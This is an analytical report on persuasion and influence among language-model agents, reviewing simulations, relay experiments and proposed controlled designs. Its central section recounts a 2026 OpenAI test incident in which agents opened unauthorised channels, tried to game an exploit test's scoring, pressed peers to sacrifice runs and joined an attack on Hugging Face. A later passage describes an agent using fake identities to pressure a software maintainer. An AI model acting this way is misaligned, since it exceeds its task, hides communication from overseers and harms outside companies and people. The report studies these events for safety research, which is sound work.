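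Seeing more of the single persuader's posts in a round did not reliably predict a larger change of opinion, even though the size of the networks' response looks like strong evidence of persuasion. The design may have hidden an effect, because the simulation started agents close to the persuader with a more favourable opinion, so those likely to see the most posts also had the least room to change. The simulation also described each agent's current opinion in that agent's instructions, which could have made small changes last.

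The link was clearer with two persuaders. On all four models, agents that saw more posts from one side moved further towards it. Over a run of about 50 such posts, the shift added up to between 0.16 and 0.26 for the side in favour, and between 0.22 and 0.32 for the side against. These are associations, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to agents.

The agents that passed on the persuaders' positions are more relevant to undesigned influence, since nobody had told them to persuade anyone. Repeated exposure to the opposing side's position through these agents was associated with a further shift of 0.015 to 0.053 over a run. This effect was much smaller than that of the persuader's own posts on three of the models, but on Gemini 2.5 Pro a relayed message had about as much effect as a direct one. Relayed messages from the side in favour had a detectable effect on only two of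 the four models.

When an agent sees a position repeated in a neighbour's post, it is unclear whether the agent is persuaded by the restated argument or swayed by one more neighbour holding that position. The agents' messages do little to settle this, since only 0.18% of them openly announced a change of mind, although the agents' scores moved a good deal.

Zhao and colleagues tested relays more directly by having one model persuade a second, which then tried to persuade a third. In one chain on factual questions, the success rate was 54.2% when the first model addressed the third directly, but 19.6% when a weaker model passed the argument on. If only the answer mattered, relaying it should not have lowered the rate, so something in the original argument must have been lost. On matters of opinion, a relay sometimes did slightly better than the original speaker. In one chain the rate was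 65.5% with the relay and 63.9% without it, though a difference that small could be chance.

The shape of the network may matter less in larger populations. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports simulations with up to 10,000 agents, in which a standard measure of network connectivity did not explain where opinions ended up. This result may be consistent with the weaker response in the densely connected Twitter network, because that was only one network and it differed from the others in more than its number of connections. In the same simulations, populations running on four of the eight models confidently adopted false claims.

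### Social proof among people and models

Someone who thinks language models can persuade one another may object that this standard is too high. People also rely on social proof, treating what others do as a guide to what is right. The psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s that people often give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line if everyone else in the room has given it. In *Influence*, a standard work on persuasion, Robert Cialdini counts social proof among the basic principles. If an advertiser who writes that nine out of ten dentists recommend a toothpaste is persuading people, it seems unfair to say that an agent doing the same thing is not.

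Following a majority can also be sensible. Suppose 100 agents have to pick the better of two options, and each picks correctly 55% of the time, independently of the others. If they split 60–40, the odds that the majority is right are about 55 to 1, so an agent that joins the majority is learning from evidence. People seem to treat both human and AI majorities this way. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, participants were more likely to choose an option, and more confident in it, when the evidence from their advisers favoured it more strongly, and human and AI advisers had much the same influence.

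The objection is right about speakers who use social proof. In the bearings example, a rival that withdraws because it sees four other bidders withdraw is conforming. If an agent tells the rival about those withdrawals to make it leave, and would have mentioned something else if nobody had withdrawn, the agent is persuading it by means of conformity. The persuaders in the Twitter networks often did this. Those running on OpenAI's models used social proof and appeals to commitment more than the other techniques in Cialdini's list.

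But it does not make De Marzo and colleagues' agents persuaders. No agent in those groups chose what the others saw. The agents followed the majority, but they could not have been learning from evidence, because neither letter was better than the other and the majority's choice therefore carried no information.

The calculation about majorities also assumes that the agents judge independently, which copies of one model do not. If a model misreads a remark as sarcastic, a hundred copies of it will probably make the same mistake, so their agreement adds almost nothing to the first answer. Agents that have already copied one another's answers add nothing either. Human crowds have similar problems, but their members at least differ in what they have read and experienced. If an agent counts a hundred agreeing copies as a hundred separate witnesses, any speaker could exploit that error by running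 more copies of itself.

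## What agents did when nobody told them to persuade

In July 2026, more than a thousand agents, nearly all of them copies of one model, started messaging one another during tests at OpenAI. The tests had nothing to do with influence, and OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. Within days, some agents were assigning others work and pressing them to take risks for the group. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

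*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents wrote to one another. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning.

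### A message board nobody planned

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must prove that it can exploit it. Some tasks are impossible by accident. In its report on the incident, OpenAI counted 198 tasks out of 898 that no model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another on a shared system.

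An agent that had decided its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, five days after the first message, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These agents were not typical of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, most of which never took part. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198 unsolved ones, and that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part. So the board mostly brought together agents that had an unsolved task, plenty of room to reason and an interest in getting around the rules. Agents with ordinary work might have cooperated much less.

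Most of their messages look more like an exchange of information than like persuasion:

| Kind of message | Number sent, 7–13 July |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as assignments and vetoes | 3,810 |

The table probably understates attempts to persuade. The software sorted messages by the label at the start, so it counted a reply as information even if the reply urged another agent to do something.

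### One coordinator and many assignments

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder but able to do much more work before its run ended. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer decided to delegate work and became the main coordinator, although no person had assigned it that role.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share seems to have fallen from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, when other coordinators were busier. These figures are uncertain because they compare counts that used two different ways of recognising an assignment. The coordinator also influenced agents it never wrote to, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced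 back to it.

Assigning work is a form of influence, but it need not involve persuasion. An agent looking for useful work may have accepted the first job it saw. The agents also developed rules for working together that let an agent claim ownership of a job, put something on hold or veto a plan.

In one team, only the owner of a shared file had permission to change it. When the file disappeared and the owner did not reply, another agent wondered whether breaking the rule would be worse than leaving the file missing. It checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Nobody had to argue for the rule, because the agents already treated it as binding.

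The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

Agents could also post under any name. On 13 July, one of them admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted response. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that others could check that the same agent had written them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. Signing let agents build a reputation, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

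### Why so many agents joined the attack

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours by then, over 90% joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical. There are several possible explanations for why they joined, one of which is that the group persuaded its members to do something they would otherwise have refused to do.

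The agents already agreed on what they wanted. Most had an impossible task, and a general way to trick the scoring would have helped all of them. There is no sign that one agent's success would have harmed another. Even cheap talk can change behaviour when interests coincide like this. One agent, on finding the board, wrote that maybe it should join one of the existing projects, and many others took up work with as little deliberation. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

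Shared goals explain why the agents were willing to work together, but not why they chose this project over the others on the board. The timing suggests that useful information drew them to it. About a fifth of the agents were involved in the attack when one of them found a technique that worked against Hugging Face's systems. A second agent reproduced it and posted the result, and participation climbed quickly. Agents could try the technique themselves instead of relying on the other agents' claims.

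The timing also suggests that conformity isn't the whole explanation. If the agents had simply followed the majority, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did with their meaningless letters, they would have stayed out of an attack that only a fifth of them had joined. Conformity may have taken over later, once most agents were taking part. One agent justified continuing this way: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

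Whether other ideas spread also seems to have depended on how useful they were. At least three agents apparently discovered another technique before the agent whose version the group adopted. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the earlier versions didn't spread, but the adopted version came with code and instructions that other agents could use immediately.

The first agent to set up its own mailbox on the board announced it to everyone and received nothing. About five hours later, another agent independently had the same idea because the main list of messages had become too long. Mailboxes then spread, and at least one agent copied the idea for the same reason. Like the letters in the naming game, mailboxes became a convention across the group, but they had a practical advantage over what came before.

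Agents may instead have taken requests from other agents as instructions. Post-training teaches language models to do what they are told, and an assignment from a coordinator looks much like one from a user. One agent reasoned, "We should obey collective." Another noted that the board had not prohibited something the agent wanted to do, as if the board had the authority to decide.

To find out what moved the agents, Wijk and colleagues had an AI model tag the reasoning of 100 that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

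| Motive | Agents |
|---|---|
| Learning how the test was scored, or gaining access to the scoring | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, so if the tags are right, obedience cannot explain most of the participation. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the tags carefully.

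The table suggests that the agents were mostly self-interested, but it doesn't show where they got the idea that attacking Hugging Face would serve their interests. The board's founder first suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials because it thought a private dataset there might contain useful information. Suppose an agent read on the board that Hugging Face might hold clues about the scoring, then joined the attack to look for them. The tags would show only that it wanted the clues, even though another agent had given it a reason to want something new. This is persuasion by information if the other agent chose its message to have that effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OpenAI as listing "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes of the incident.

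### What the agents had learned in training

The remaining explanation is that the agents had learned to collaborate before the test. OpenAI trains its leading models to divide up work and exchange information through a special tool. The tool was not available in the test, but the habit of working with other agents could have carried over. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI trained this model partly "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration", according to a passage of its report quoted by CyberScoop.

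Training may also have taught the models to improvise. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have it and left a note asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. OpenAI wiped this earlier board of notes before the July test, but it had trained the research model while the board existed.

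OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from its training runs and found rare cases in which agents without the official tool had used improvised channels. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that other agents were not supposed to have, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when agents generalised from training with the official tool.

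This is the most convincing explanation of how the board grew so fast, because it accounts for agents recognising a few odd messages as an invitation to collaborate. It also gives some support to the view that interaction creates abilities, because these agents were still learning when they read one another's messages. If the messages helped them complete their tasks, the reward would have indirectly encouraged communication.

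But OpenAI's evidence is about whether agents communicated and what they shared. Nobody measured whether they were better at changing another agent's mind by the end of training. The official tool had also rewarded cooperation from the start, so the improvised version was partly a product of design. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released to the public, rather than on the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have had similar training, but OpenAI does not say.

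The evidence about training also comes only from OpenAI. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the question of how the behaviour arose, so they could not check the company's explanation.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

None of these explanations fully explains why some agents took risks for the others. Some of the group's projects needed experiments that could make an agent fail its own task or end its run early. The results would go to the board, often too late for the agent that ran the experiment to use them. The coordinator therefore assigned some agents with large budgets as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and tried to convince them to volunteer.

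One of the agents they approached, KAM1196A, had promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter urged it to go ahead, saying it had nothing to lose because it had already seen an answer it was not supposed to see and would fail anyway. The recruiter added that the information would save hundreds of others, and ended with "please honor commit". KAM1196A wrote that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that continuity and fairness were reasons to go ahead. It decided to keep its promise.

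This is the clearest case of persuasion in the incident. The recruiter chose reasons that suited the listener's situation, and the listener weighed them before deciding. The recruiter also appealed to a promise, a familiar technique that Cialdini calls commitment.

Another agent hesitated to sacrifice its run because it still had a very large budget and would lose its own chance of success. Others told it to sacrifice the run immediately. It agreed, reasoning that its chances were probably close to zero already. In a third case, one agent urged another to try something that might crash the second agent's run. The second agent agreed, announced the experiment, and sent no further messages. After about ten minutes, the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

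Not all the agents went along. The agent that first suggested one kind of risky experiment prepared a more ambitious version for itself, but cancelled it shortly before finishing its task because it calculated that the risk to its own result outweighed the likely benefit.

The recruiters' main argument was also wrong. The agents believed that the scoring would check how they had obtained their answers and would fail those that had seen an answer improperly. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent in KAM1196A's position had more to lose than it or the recruiter realised. The recruiter was probably not lying, since the whole board shared the belief, which came from reading the research paper on the test. But the false belief made it seem that an agent would lose nothing by making the sacrifice, and repetition on the board helped the belief persist.

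Other errors spread in the same way. After two large waves of crashes and restarts, one agent predicted when the next would come and convinced others to speed up their plans, but the wave did not come then. The group was better at correcting mistakes when new evidence arrived quickly. For example, agents stopped believing an earlier forecast of the same kind as soon as the predicted time passed.

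The recruiters are strong evidence that agents persuade without a person telling them to, although another agent did tell them to. The coordinator's idea of using recruiters is perhaps more interesting, since nobody suggested it as far as the transcripts show.

The recruiters are much weaker evidence that interaction made agents able to persuade. They appealed to promises, the good of the group and how little helping would take. People have written many arguments like these, so a language model could probably produce them on request. The incident happened during a test, with no further training, so any improvement between 8 and 13 July would have had to come from what the agents read or saved in their notes.

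### When the group said no

Agents could also use the board to restrain one another. One agent realised it could email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It wondered whether this would be social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) and asked on the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the email because it would be an unwanted approach to a real person, and the first agent dropped the plan.

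The agent that vetoed the email had itself found the Hugging Face credentials and the technique that led others to rush to join the attack. It was apparently willing to break into a company's systems but not to deceive a researcher. Post-training might have discouraged manipulating people more strongly than it discouraged hacking, especially in a model taking a hacking test, though Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this.

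The agent that asked for a veto already had doubts, so the reply may only have confirmed them. Refusals based on ethics were rare. One agent decided to stay out of the attack because it considered the activity malicious, and another declined to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but carried on in other ways. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

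One agent did consider keeping a method from the others until it had found what it wanted, because a rush of agents using the method might lead someone to fix the weakness it relied on. The group mostly had no conflicts of interest, but this was a small one, and the theory of communication predicts that an agent in that situation would consider withholding information.

### What the records can show

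In a random sample of 100 messages, Wijk and colleagues traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and nearly all the rest to a likely author. So there is no doubt, as there was with the posts on Moltbook, about whether people wrote these messages.

It is harder to say why the agents acted as they did. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that some of the attacking agents also ran on. Its analysis often adopted the agents' point of view, and Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated and reasoned. They checked what they could, but they had to rely on its summaries for many of the individual stories. In KAM1196A's case, they are not certain that they matched the two halves of the recruiter's message correctly, or that KAM1196A went through with the experiment.

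They also could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their account before publication, though they write that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted.

Even with perfect records, this would be a single incident without a control group. It can disprove a general claim, such as that agents persuade one another only when a researcher's prompt tells them to, because one well-documented exception is enough and the recruiters provide several. The records can also rule out explanations that contradict the order of events, such as that the attack spread only because most agents were already taking part.

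We cannot tell from the incident what would have happened without the messages. KAM1196A had already promised to run the experiment when the recruiter pressed it, and it might have done so without the pressure. Some agents might have attacked Hugging Face without any encouragement, since agents in an unrelated training run had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May. Comparing the agents on the board with the tens of thousands that never found it would not settle the question, because the two groups had different tasks and budgets.

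The records also don't include a success rate. Wijk and colleagues had the AI model search for agents that helped others at no benefit to themselves, so it was bound to find striking examples. Nobody counted how many agents the recruiters approached or how many ignored them, so 10 agreements could mean that the recruiters were very convincing, if they approached 12 agents, or that they mostly failed, if they approached 500.

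The set-up also contributed, though nobody designed it to produce persuasion. The tasks were impossible, the agents had unusually large budgets, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into systems outside its task. When the model ran with the instructions and software from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its usual level in tests. The experiments measured break-ins, so it is still unknown whether ordinary instructions would also make agents less likely to pressure one another.

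### Simulated towns and a real maintainer

Emergence World 2, published in September 2026, placed agents in simulated towns and reported cases of false information, social pressure and contact with people outside the simulation. These cases may not show persuasion, because social pressure can also involve conformity or coercion, and false information may not deceive anyone.

The agents in the simulation had assigned roles and goals, and a company published the results. A role can call for persuasion without mentioning it, as the prisoner's did in the experiment by Campedelli and colleagues. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence of agents starting to persuade by themselves than the Hugging Face incident is. It is more relevant to what companies should expect when they give agents roles and let them interact.

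In August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute described an agent that used fake identities to pressure someone outside any simulation. That person, who maintained a piece of software and decided which changes to accept, refused.

This attempt at influence failed, so it is no evidence of an ability to persuade. It was also at least partly deceptive, because it relied on the maintainer believing the identities were real. Fake identities let a single agent create the appearance of social proof.

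People had used the tactic on maintainers before. In 2022, a group of accounts pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to share control of it. Security researchers now suspect those accounts were fake. The person who gained that control later hid a backdoor in the program. After the backdoor was discovered in 2024, people wrote a great deal about how the pressure had worked, and a language model trained since then could have learned the method from that writing. The agent could therefore have come up with the plan without practicing against other agents, even if nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

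## How to test whether interaction is the cause

Nobody measured how well the agents in these incidents could persuade before they met other agents. Watching more incidents would not solve this problem because, as with Schelling's counters, researchers can't infer the cause from the pattern alone. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recommends intervening in simulated groups and measuring the effect. For persuasion, that means letting some agents interact, giving others a different kind of practice, and then testing how well they all persuade. Researchers would also have to check that the agents' messages affect anyone, which is easy to get wrong.

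### Whether anyone is listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling from positive listening. An agent signals if its messages are related to what it sees or does, and another agent listens if those messages change its behaviour. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks on games in which the two agents could exchange symbols before each chose an action. A table that changed every round determined their payoffs.

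Two agents can seem to be communicating even when one's messages hardly ever affect what the other does. In one experiment, an agent learned to send symbols that matched its next action, but changing only the message had practically no effect on the listener's actions in 89% of games with two actions per player and 99.9% of games with eight.

The signals appeared even when software replaced every message with a random one throughout training. On a scale where 0 means no link between an agent's messages and its actions, these agents scored 0.198, compared with 0.202 for agents whose real messages reached the listener. The link was a by-product of using one network to produce both the message and the action, and the score fell to 0.028 with separate networks. Listeners had little use for the signals because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

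Replacing a message with a realistic one from another occasion is a better test of persuasion than counting persuasive messages or removing them. Counting them does not show that they persuade anyone, and a network that has always received messages may do badly without them even if they meant nothing. In the bearings example, researchers would return the rival to the moment before it withdrew and replace the report of late shipments with a message of similar length from a different auction. They would repeat this many times, since a language model may respond differently each time. If the rival withdraws just as often, the report of late shipments was not the reason.

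Several recent experiments apply this test to language models. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) studies models that exchange internal calculations instead of words. For one model, communication seemed to make almost no difference on mathematics problems because the effect of a message's content cancelled out the effect of receiving any message at all. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) swaps messages between questions and, on one set of questions, uses only replacements from questions with a different answer, since others might give the same advice. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) replays a decision under seven conditions, including unrelated text, no message, and the agent's own words attributed to its partner.

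Tests like these can show that a message changed a decision, but they do not show where the speaker's skill came from.

### Coordination without messages

Interaction can also leave traces in a group's overall behaviour. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for these traces by measuring information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the amount gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

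Suppose an observer uses what two agents know to predict whether a lathe will sell. If both agents have read the same price list, that information is redundant, because either agent could supply it. If only one has inspected the lathe, the result of the inspection is unique to that agent. Synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, if a lamp lights whenever two tossed coins match, neither coin alone helps to predict the lamp, but the two together predict it perfectly. The total is the sum of these parts:

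total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Researchers can measure how much information each agent provides separately and how much both provide together. These three measurements aren't enough to determine four unknown quantities (the redundant information, the information unique to each agent and the synergistic information), so researchers also have to choose a definition of redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a common choice, the smaller of the two separate amounts. If one agent provides 0.3 bits, the other 0.2 and both together 0.6, then 0.2 bits are redundant, 0.1 are unique to the first agent, none are unique to the second and 0.3 are synergistic. Other definitions can give different amounts.

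Riedl applied this to a guessing game with ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent named a whole number, and the group won when the numbers added up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They could not exchange messages, see one another's guesses or know how many agents were playing. If they all lowered their guesses in the same way after hearing "too high", the total could swing back and forth around the target, so responding differently from one another was a better strategy.

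Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first only explained the game. The second gave every agent a persona, with an occupation, personality and values. The third added an instruction to "think about what other agents might do". Riedl compared the guesses with shuffled versions of the same data to find out how much apparent synergy could arise by chance.

Groups given any of the three prompts showed more synergy than the shuffled data. On one of the main tests, only about 3.5% of the groups were individually significant at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the evidence comes from combining hundreds of groups. Personas made the agents' roles more distinct, and the instruction to think about others made them even more distinct. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped predict the group's next error only when the agents were given that instruction.

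The prompts made no significant difference to how often groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl suggests that a group needs a shared direction as well as different contributions.

These results show that agents can coordinate and achieve synergy without persuading one another. The agents in the game had no way to send arguments, and they adjusted to one another only through the shared feedback.

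Persuasion can also occur without synergy. If one agent convinces a thousand rivals that the seller is unreliable, they all end up with the same information, which makes it redundant. Riedl and Rosas propose that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. By that standard, this persuasion might not count as emergence. The standard is useful for deciding whether a team is more than a collection of individuals, but a test of persuasion has to measure what happens to listeners.

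### What would count as a new ability

Researchers who study training have a similar problem telling whether it elicits an ability the model already had or creates a new one. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose asking what a model can produce within a practical limit on attempts and computing. Under their proposal, training elicits an ability if it makes something already within that limit more likely, and creates one if it brings something new within the limit.

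Li and Liu count even rare behaviour as already present if it turns up when researchers sample many replies. This makes it harder to show that interaction created an ability than under the standard suggested earlier, which was whether a good prompt can produce it.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this by giving a small model with a search tool 64 attempts at each question. On 100 questions that required two linked searches, the original model answered 77 correctly at least once. After reinforcement learning, it answered 81, gaining five and losing one. They conclude that training expanded what the model could do. But on mathematics questions, which were not part of the training, the same comparison gave three gains and three losses, so five gains may not be far above chance. *KARL* (2026) reports a clearer case, in which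 a trained search agent did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen.

Both models learned by trial and error without a rival, so showing that an ability is new does not show that interaction created it.

The boundary is also less sharp than the two terms suggest. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) recommends testing separately whether a model can carry out the parts of a task and whether it can combine them. A bidding agent might be able to work out what a rival doubts, find the relevant delivery record and explain it clearly, yet never do all three in one negotiation unless a prompt spells out the steps. Interaction could then teach it to combine skills it had already learned in training.

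Listeners are inconsistent, so repeated attempts at persuasion can appear to succeed by chance. If a listener changes its answer at random 2% of the time, 64 attempts have about a 73% chance of producing at least one apparent success. Researchers should therefore send any successful message again to fresh copies of the listener and check that it keeps working.

### A controlled experiment

An experiment could randomly assign many copies of one language model to three kinds of practice in auctions like the one for bearings. Every copy would get the same neutral instructions, auctions and amount of computing.

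In the interaction group, agents bid against rivals that are also learning. The agents exchange messages and keep what they learn as weight updates or saved notes.

In the solitary group, each agent works through the same auctions without a partner. It drafts messages, criticises and revises them, and learns from the drafts it judges best. This group would show how much agents improve just by spending time on the task.

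In the shuffled group, agents also bid against rivals, but software replaces every message with one from another auction. These agents read as many persuasive messages as the interacting agents do. However, nobody answers their arguments, and they cannot learn which of their own messages work.

The researchers then stop all learning and test the agents on listeners none of them has met, preferably models from several developers and some people. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that direct training in persuasion carried over to unfamiliar models, as Cheng and You also found, so such tests are practical. In half the trials, the researchers prompt the agent only to buy cheaply, to see whether it persuades unasked. In the other half, they give it the best persuasion prompt they can find, to see how well it can persuade. They exclude successes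 that relied on false claims or threats.

Here is an invented set of results for trials with the ordinary prompt. A success is a listener that withdraws from the auction.

| Group | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before any practice | 20% |
| After solitary practice | 26% |
| After practice with shuffled messages | 27% |
| After interaction | 38% |

The interacting agents rose from 20% to 38%, but solitary practice accounted for 6 of those 18 points, so interaction added 12. A researcher who tested only the interacting agents might credit interaction with all 18. The shuffled group suggests that reading other agents' messages was not enough to produce the 12-point gain.

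The size of the experiment depends on the difference it has to detect. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting a real one. For success rates of 26% and 38%, the approximate number of trials in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.26 × 0.74 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.12² ≈ 233

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much the results vary by chance, and 0.12 is the difference between the groups. Because the difference is squared, small effects take many more trials to detect. Distinguishing solitary practice from shuffled messages, at 26% and 27%, would take more than 30,000 trials per group.

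The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) argues that agents which have talked to one another are not independent, so each interacting population counts as only one case. If all 233 trials used agents from one population, that population's success might come from a tactic that one member happened to discover. If each population instead supplied ten trials, and results within a population had a correlation of 0.1, the experiment would need about 1.9 times as many trials, or 443 per group, from about 45 separate populations.

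A clear 12-point effect would leave open whether agents need rivals that adapt. To test this, one more group could practise on listeners that never learn, like the simulated customers in El and Zou's experiment. If that group also reached 38%, agents would need an audience to learn from, but not adaptive rivals.

### What each view predicts

The three views disagree most clearly about what happens when every group gets the best available prompt:

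| View | Before practice | After solitary or shuffled practice | After interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction creates the ability | Success stays low | Small gains at most | Much higher success, even with new listeners |
| Training had already supplied the ability | Success is already high | About the same | About the same |
| The experiment produces the result | Success depends on the prompt and scoring rule | Success changes with them in the same way | Any lead disappears when researchers change them |

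The hypothetical 12-point effect is therefore compatible with two of the views. The 38% came from trials with an ordinary prompt, and interaction may only have led the agents to use an ability they already had. If a better prompt raises unpractised agents to 38% and gives the interacting agents no further advantage, the view that training supplied the ability is right. If the unpractised agents stay near 20% whatever the prompt, interaction has added to the other agents' ability.

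The result could easily fall in between. With the best prompt, unpractised agents might succeed 30% of the time, solitary agents 31% and interacting agents 39%. Much of the apparent gain from interaction would then be elicitation, but the 8-point gap between interacting and solitary agents would still need an explanation.

The result is harder to attribute to the experiment's design here than in most published cases, because a leading prompt given to every group cannot easily explain why one group does better. Such a prompt could still explain why all the groups try to persuade. The scoring rule could also exaggerate a small difference, so the researchers should record how far each listener's belief moved as well as whether the listener withdrew.

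### The closest experiments so far

No published experiment appears to combine all these features, but several from 2026 have some of them and give a reason to take solitary practice seriously.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to the design. They gave eight copies of a Qwen model private briefs about how to divide a public budget. In one condition, the copies held 30 rounds of conversations. In the second, each copy wrote alone with the same number of model calls, and in the third, the copies did neither. All the copies answered a personality questionnaire before and after.

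In two scenarios, conversation shifted the agents' descriptions of themselves by about 0.91 points more than neither conversing nor writing, summed over five personality traits. Solitary writing shifted them by about 0.70 points more, roughly three-quarters as much. The difference between conversation and solitary writing could be chance, since each scenario had only eight interacting populations and five solitary ones. Zheng and colleagues emphasise that interaction changed the agents, but their control suggests that much of the change came from producing a lot of text. They also didn't test whether the agents could change anyone else's mind.

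In *From Solo to Social Learning*, Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026) studied agents that kept and revised written instructions for doing tasks. They compared agents that could copy instructions from others with agents that had to learn alone, counting the cost of all the computing each used. Copying helped agents using one model find useful instructions sooner and agents using another spend less on searching, but neither group did better than independent learners at the same cost. In a simpler game, agents usually copied something better than they had found themselves, but copying meant that fewer of them looked for anything new.

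This counts against the idea that putting agents together will generally improve them. It is weaker evidence about persuasion between rivals, because the view that interaction creates abilities depends on one agent's progress making another's task harder. These agents worked on separate tasks, so that did not happen.

Studies of teamwork also show why the systems being compared should use equal amounts of computing. *PACE* (2026) examined 318 comparisons from five studies. In 53 of them, several agents beat a single answer from one model but did no better than several separate answers from models that never communicated. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than one agent given the same number of model calls, a difference that could easily be chance.

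*Is this machine playing?* (2026) offers a good way to measure what agents retain. It compared 13 agents that had spent 30 hours in a simulated world with 13 fresh ones that differed only in their saved notes. In one task, the experienced agents placed an average of 10.3 objects on a spire, compared with 3.5 for the fresh ones. The notes clearly helped, but without a group that spent 30 hours alone, the comparison cannot show how much the agents gained from one another.

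### Obstacles

If the training data already described the auctions, agents would succeed more often before any practice, much as knowledge of coordination games may have helped agents in the naming game. This cannot by itself make one group better than another, because every group starts from the same model. But a rival's message might remind an agent of a tactic from a negotiation manual in the training data, and the agent would then appear to have learned the tactic through interaction. The shuffled group helps to detect this, since its members read similar messages. Using invented goods and delivery records would also help, although the model would still have its general knowledge of how to argue.

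Models may also notice that they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were. A model that suspects a test of persuasion might hold back, perhaps because post-training discourages manipulation. If it held back before practice but not afterwards, researchers could mistake a change in willingness for a new ability. Researchers could hide the test among ordinary auctions and search the agents' written reasoning for signs of suspicion, but a model may not write down everything that affects its choices.

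The hardest practical problem is finding suitable listeners. Language models are cheap to run and can repeat the same decision hundreds of times, but they share weaknesses, such as being persuaded by meaningless padding. An agent that learned to exploit these weaknesses could persuade every model in the final test and still fail to persuade people. Using another model to judge whether a listener was convinced could introduce the same weaknesses into the scoring.

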